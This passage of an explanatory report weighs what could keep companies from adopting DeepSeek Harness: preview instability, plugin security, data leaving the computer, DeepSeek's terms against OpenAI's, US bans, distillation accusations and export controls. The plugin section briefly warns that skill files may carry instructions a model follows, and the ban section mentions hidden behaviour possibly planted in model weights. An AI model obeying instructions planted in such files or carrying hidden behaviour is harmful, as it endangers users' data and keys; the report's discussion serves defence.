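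The unnamed experts' prediction is the hardest to judge because neither of its conditions has been met. DeepSeek hasn't opened the marketplace or the support programme, and it hasn't published how many users stay. Price also remains DeepSeek's clearest advantage. A good test would be whether users with several plugins stay with its models after a price rise or after a competitor releases a cheaper model. GPT-6 Luna, which already costs less than V4.1-Flash at peak times, may soon provide that test.

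## What could keep companies from adopting DeepSeek Harness?

For most companies, the main obstacle is where their data goes. By default, DeepSeek Harness sends code and documents to DeepSeek in China, on terms that favour DeepSeek. A company can avoid this by getting the model from another provider. Suppliers to the US government have a harder problem, because a federal order excludes DeepSeek's products wherever they run. The program is also still a preview, and its plugins need careful handling.

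### A preview without a support contract

DeepSeek warns of breaking changes in capital letters on the project's GitHub page, and it said in its launch announcement that even core plugins and basic interfaces would keep changing. The software was still a preview in early November, and DeepSeek was releasing new versions quickly. It published a test version of 0.2.2 on 3 November and had a release candidate by 7 November.

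A company can protect itself by staying on one version and testing each update with its own plugins before rolling it out. The MIT licence lets it keep using an old version indefinitely, but any faults in that version will remain. In August 2026, security researchers reported a serious flaw in the earliest versions, and DeepSeek fixed it within days.

DeepSeek doesn't appear to sell a support contract for its harness, and the MIT licence provides no warranty. If an update stops a company's plugins from working, the company has to fix them itself, hire someone or ask for help on GitHub.

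The service behind the harness can fail too. DeepSeek's website and API were partly down on 3 November, and its API terms include no availability guarantee. V4-Pro's weights are open, so a company can get the model from another host while DeepSeek's service is down.

### Plugins with access to files and keys

Plugins are outside code, often written by developers the company doesn't know. 虎嗅 warns that they may handle company data, call internal systems and run code, so a flaw in one can endanger the whole agent. In August, DeepSeek's documentation described installing plugins directly from GitHub. It mentioned no official registry, no list of approved plugins and no signatures to show who published the code and whether anyone had altered it. Outside marketplaces have since made plugins easier to find and update, but that doesn't make them safe. DeepSeek's planned marketplace could make them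 safer if it includes security checks.

Until then, companies can treat a plugin like any other outside code. They should read it and the packages it depends on before installing it. They should also read skill files, since the model may follow any instructions in them.

The next step is to specify an exact version. A GitHub address often points to the newest code, so the same installation command can fetch something different next week. If the command names one saved state of the code, everyone gets exactly what the reviewer read, even if a criminal later takes over the author's account. The drawback, as with the harness itself, is that somebody has to review and install the security fixes.

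The last precaution is to run the whole program in a virtual machine that contains only the relevant project. Sandboxing the agent's commands isn't enough, because plugin code runs inside the harness, which keeps its API keys on the same computer. DeepSeek supplies a component for confining programs on Linux, but the adopting company has to configure it. DeepSeek's terms also make the customer pay for any use of a stolen API key, so a separate key with a small prepaid balance limits the loss.

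Claude Code and Codex users need the same precautions. Claude Code's Mods also run inside the program, and a Codex plugin can include scripts that run on the user's computer.

### What leaves the computer

DeepSeek's *Data Processing Statement* (2026) calls the harness "local-first". By default, the harness stores conversations, tool records, file paths and API keys on the user's device and doesn't upload them without consent. This describes storage, though, and the harness must still send the model any text it works with. In the earlier example of the failing tests, the user's request, the test results and the contents of auth.ts would go to the model's provider. Files that the agent never opens would stay on the computer.

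A company can check the session log afterwards to see which files and messages the harness sent to the provider.

The harness may also send some information directly to DeepSeek. The statement mentions anonymized configuration details and lists of projects, and says users can turn this off or send the data to another address. That wording suggests reporting is on by default, but 虎嗅 said in August that it was off. Companies should check the setting, since a list of projects can reveal an unannounced product or a planned takeover even if it names no users. Plugins, web tools and other companies' models may also upload data, under their providers' policies.

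### DeepSeek's terms

DeepSeek (2026) says in its privacy policy that it stores personal data in China and keeps what users enter for as long as they have an account. It may share data with public authorities if it believes in good faith that this is necessary. DeepSeek also asks users not to submit sensitive personal data, such as health information. The hypothetical insurer from the 虎嗅 essay would therefore have trouble using DeepSeek's service for medical claims, even if its IT department had no objection to China.

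It is harder to tell whether DeepSeek trains its models on API requests. DeepSeek's (2025) API terms, last updated in January 2025, don't mention training. But in its general terms of March 2026, DeepSeek (2026) allows itself to use inputs and outputs to improve its technology after removing anything that identifies a person. Those terms cover its APIs, so the permission probably extends to work done in DeepSeek Harness. Source code could still contain trade secrets after the personal information is removed.

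Users can opt out of training on their data by turning off the "Improve the model for everyone" setting. In the blog post *Does DeepSeek Train on API Data?*, the programmer cncsmonster reports finding no such setting for API users. DeepSeek's chat service and API share one account, so turning the setting off in the chat service might also cover the API, but the terms don't confirm this. cncsmonster sensibly advises readers to assume that DeepSeek trains on API data.

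*DeepSeek and the China data question*, by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, explains that users' data goes directly to the Chinese company, with no European subsidiary in between. This makes it harder for European regulators to enforce their rules, which is an additional difficulty for European companies.

DeepSeek's API terms limit its liability to the fees the customer used in the past twelve months. In the cost section's example, a developer using V4.1-Flash off-peak spends about $17 a month, so the limit would be about $200 for one developer and $10,000 for a team of 50. Such limits are common in software contracts, but DeepSeek's low prices make this one unusually small. Chinese law applies, and customers can sue only in Hangzhou, where the company has its registered office. DeepSeek's *DSeek Open Platform Terms of Service* (2026), a separate version of the API terms, took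 effect in April, so customers should check which version applies to them.

OpenAI's terms for business customers are more favourable in most respects. The table draws on OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) and data processing addendum (2025).

| Question | DeepSeek's API | OpenAI's API |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company train on customers' data? | Unclear | It promises not to |
| Which company handles European customers' data? | DeepSeek in China | OpenAI Ireland |
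| Who pays if someone claims that the output infringes their copyright? | The terms offer the customer no protection | OpenAI, with exceptions |
| May customers train other models on the output? | Yes | Not to build competing models |

Anthropic also promises not to train on API data. These promises don't automatically apply to personal plans. Since 2025, for example, Anthropic has trained on Claude Code sessions from Pro and Max plans if the user leaves the training setting on. A company whose programmers use their own subscriptions should therefore check the training terms of the American tools too.

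### Using a different provider

Prompts go to whoever runs the model, so the simplest remedy is to keep the harness and change the provider. A company that runs V4-Flash on its own hardware can keep its prompts in-house. Fidanov found that one way of starting the program could still connect to DeepSeek, so a cautious company would also block DeepSeek's addresses on its network.

A large organization can route all requests through its own gateway, a server that passes them only to approved models. UC San Diego's *TritonAI Harness Privacy Statement* says the university's own harness keeps files and task history on the user's computer and sends selected text through such a gateway to a model. Administrators could also use a gateway with DeepSeek Harness, because it lets them set the model's address.

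### Government bans

Changing the provider doesn't satisfy every customer. On 24 July 2026, about three weeks before DeepSeek Harness came out, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they have. DHS disclosed the order only in October, as Nagle (2026) reports in *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*. Agencies can ask for exceptions, and the order doesn't cover their national security systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026).

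Woollacott (2026), in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, reports that the ban also covers contractors and subcontractors serving the agencies, and third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". On a broad reading, a software company could lose a federal customer because one of its programmers wrote part of the product with a DeepSeek model. A contractor who runs Claude in DeepSeek Harness might also violate the ban, because the harness is itself a DeepSeek product. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that third-party uses are hard to track. This makes it hard to enforce the rule and hard for suppliers to prove that they comply.

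DHS's main argument is that DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the government has broad legal power to access companies' systems. This is a good reason to keep sensitive data away from DeepSeek's service, but it doesn't apply to a model running in an American data centre. DHS also argues that the models themselves may contain malware or other weaknesses, which would be a risk wherever they run. The evidence Woollacott mentions is a set of serious flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, a different product that reveals little about the weights or the harness. Still, nobody can rule out hidden behaviour in a model by inspecting its weights, so an agency that wants certainty has a reason to avoid DeepSeek's models.

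Private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). South Korea restricted it on government computers in February 2025. Texas, New York and Virginia introduced restrictions for their state governments around the same time, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). One state's order also covers the government's wireless networks, so a visitor who uses DeepSeek over them on a private laptop could break it.

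American suppliers can run into similar trouble. In late February 2026, after a dispute over limits on the military's use of Claude, the US government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered a six-month phase-out, according to National Law Review's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Contractors that relied on Claude Code needed an alternative. A harness that works with several companies' models makes switching easier, though federal contractors would need a harness from a company other than DeepSeek.

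### Distillation and export controls

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The technique is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. DeepSeek explicitly permits it in its API terms, which helps companies that want to train a small model on their agents' work.

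The advisory doesn't forbid anyone from using DeepSeek. In *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies*, Gonzalez (2026) connects the accusations with the federal ban, but the ban order is older than the advisory, and the reasons Woollacott quotes from the order concern data and security. The risk for private companies is that Washington might go further and restrict DeepSeek's business in the United States, which would force those that depend on its API to find another provider at short notice.

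Chinese export controls also pose some risk. On 16 October, Beijing proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already released as open source and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The draft doesn't restrict API access. Foreign companies could therefore keep using the current harness and the published V4 weights, but new versions might reach them late if DeepSeek needed a licence first.

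### The home market

In China, many of these obstacles disappear or work in DeepSeek's favour. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in mainland China, and since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused companies elsewhere that are majority-owned by Chinese firms. A Chinese company that wants a coding agent with a proper contract can't simply buy Claude Code or Codex. It will probably also prefer to keep its data in China, under laws and courts it knows.

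The limits don't keep American harnesses out completely. The 虎嗅 essay mentions CC Switch, an app that helps people connect Claude Code and Codex to other companies' models. That may be good enough for an individual programmer, but it is a poor basis for a company's daily work, so DeepSeek's main competitors for Chinese business customers are other Chinese companies, such as Tencent.

### American companies that use DeepSeek anyway

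Some American companies have bought DeepSeek's service despite the concerns about data. *More US firms turn to China’s DeepSeek over pricey Silicon Valley AI* (Shen, 2026) reports that in June 2026 DeepSeek came first on a list of "trending" software suppliers from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending. The list tracks companies' first purchases from a supplier. Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian noted that these companies were paying DeepSeek directly, which suggests they were sending data to China instead of running the models themselves. Kharazian attributes this to companies looking for cheaper alternatives to OpenAI and Anthropic.

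However, very few companies were paying for DeepSeek. In April, 0.1% of the businesses in Ramp's index did, compared with 34.4% for Anthropic and 32.3% for OpenAI. A supplier starting from such a small share can top a list of new purchases and still have few customers. DeepSeek's share had reached 0.3% in January 2025, after its first burst of publicity, and then fallen.

Figures for direct payments exclude companies that get DeepSeek's models from American hosts. One such host, Fireworks AI, was also near the top of the June list, so the models probably have more American business users than the 0.1% suggests. All these figures predate DeepSeek Harness, the publication of the federal ban and the price rises after mid-August. They show that a low price can outweigh the data risk for some companies, but they don't measure adoption of the harness.
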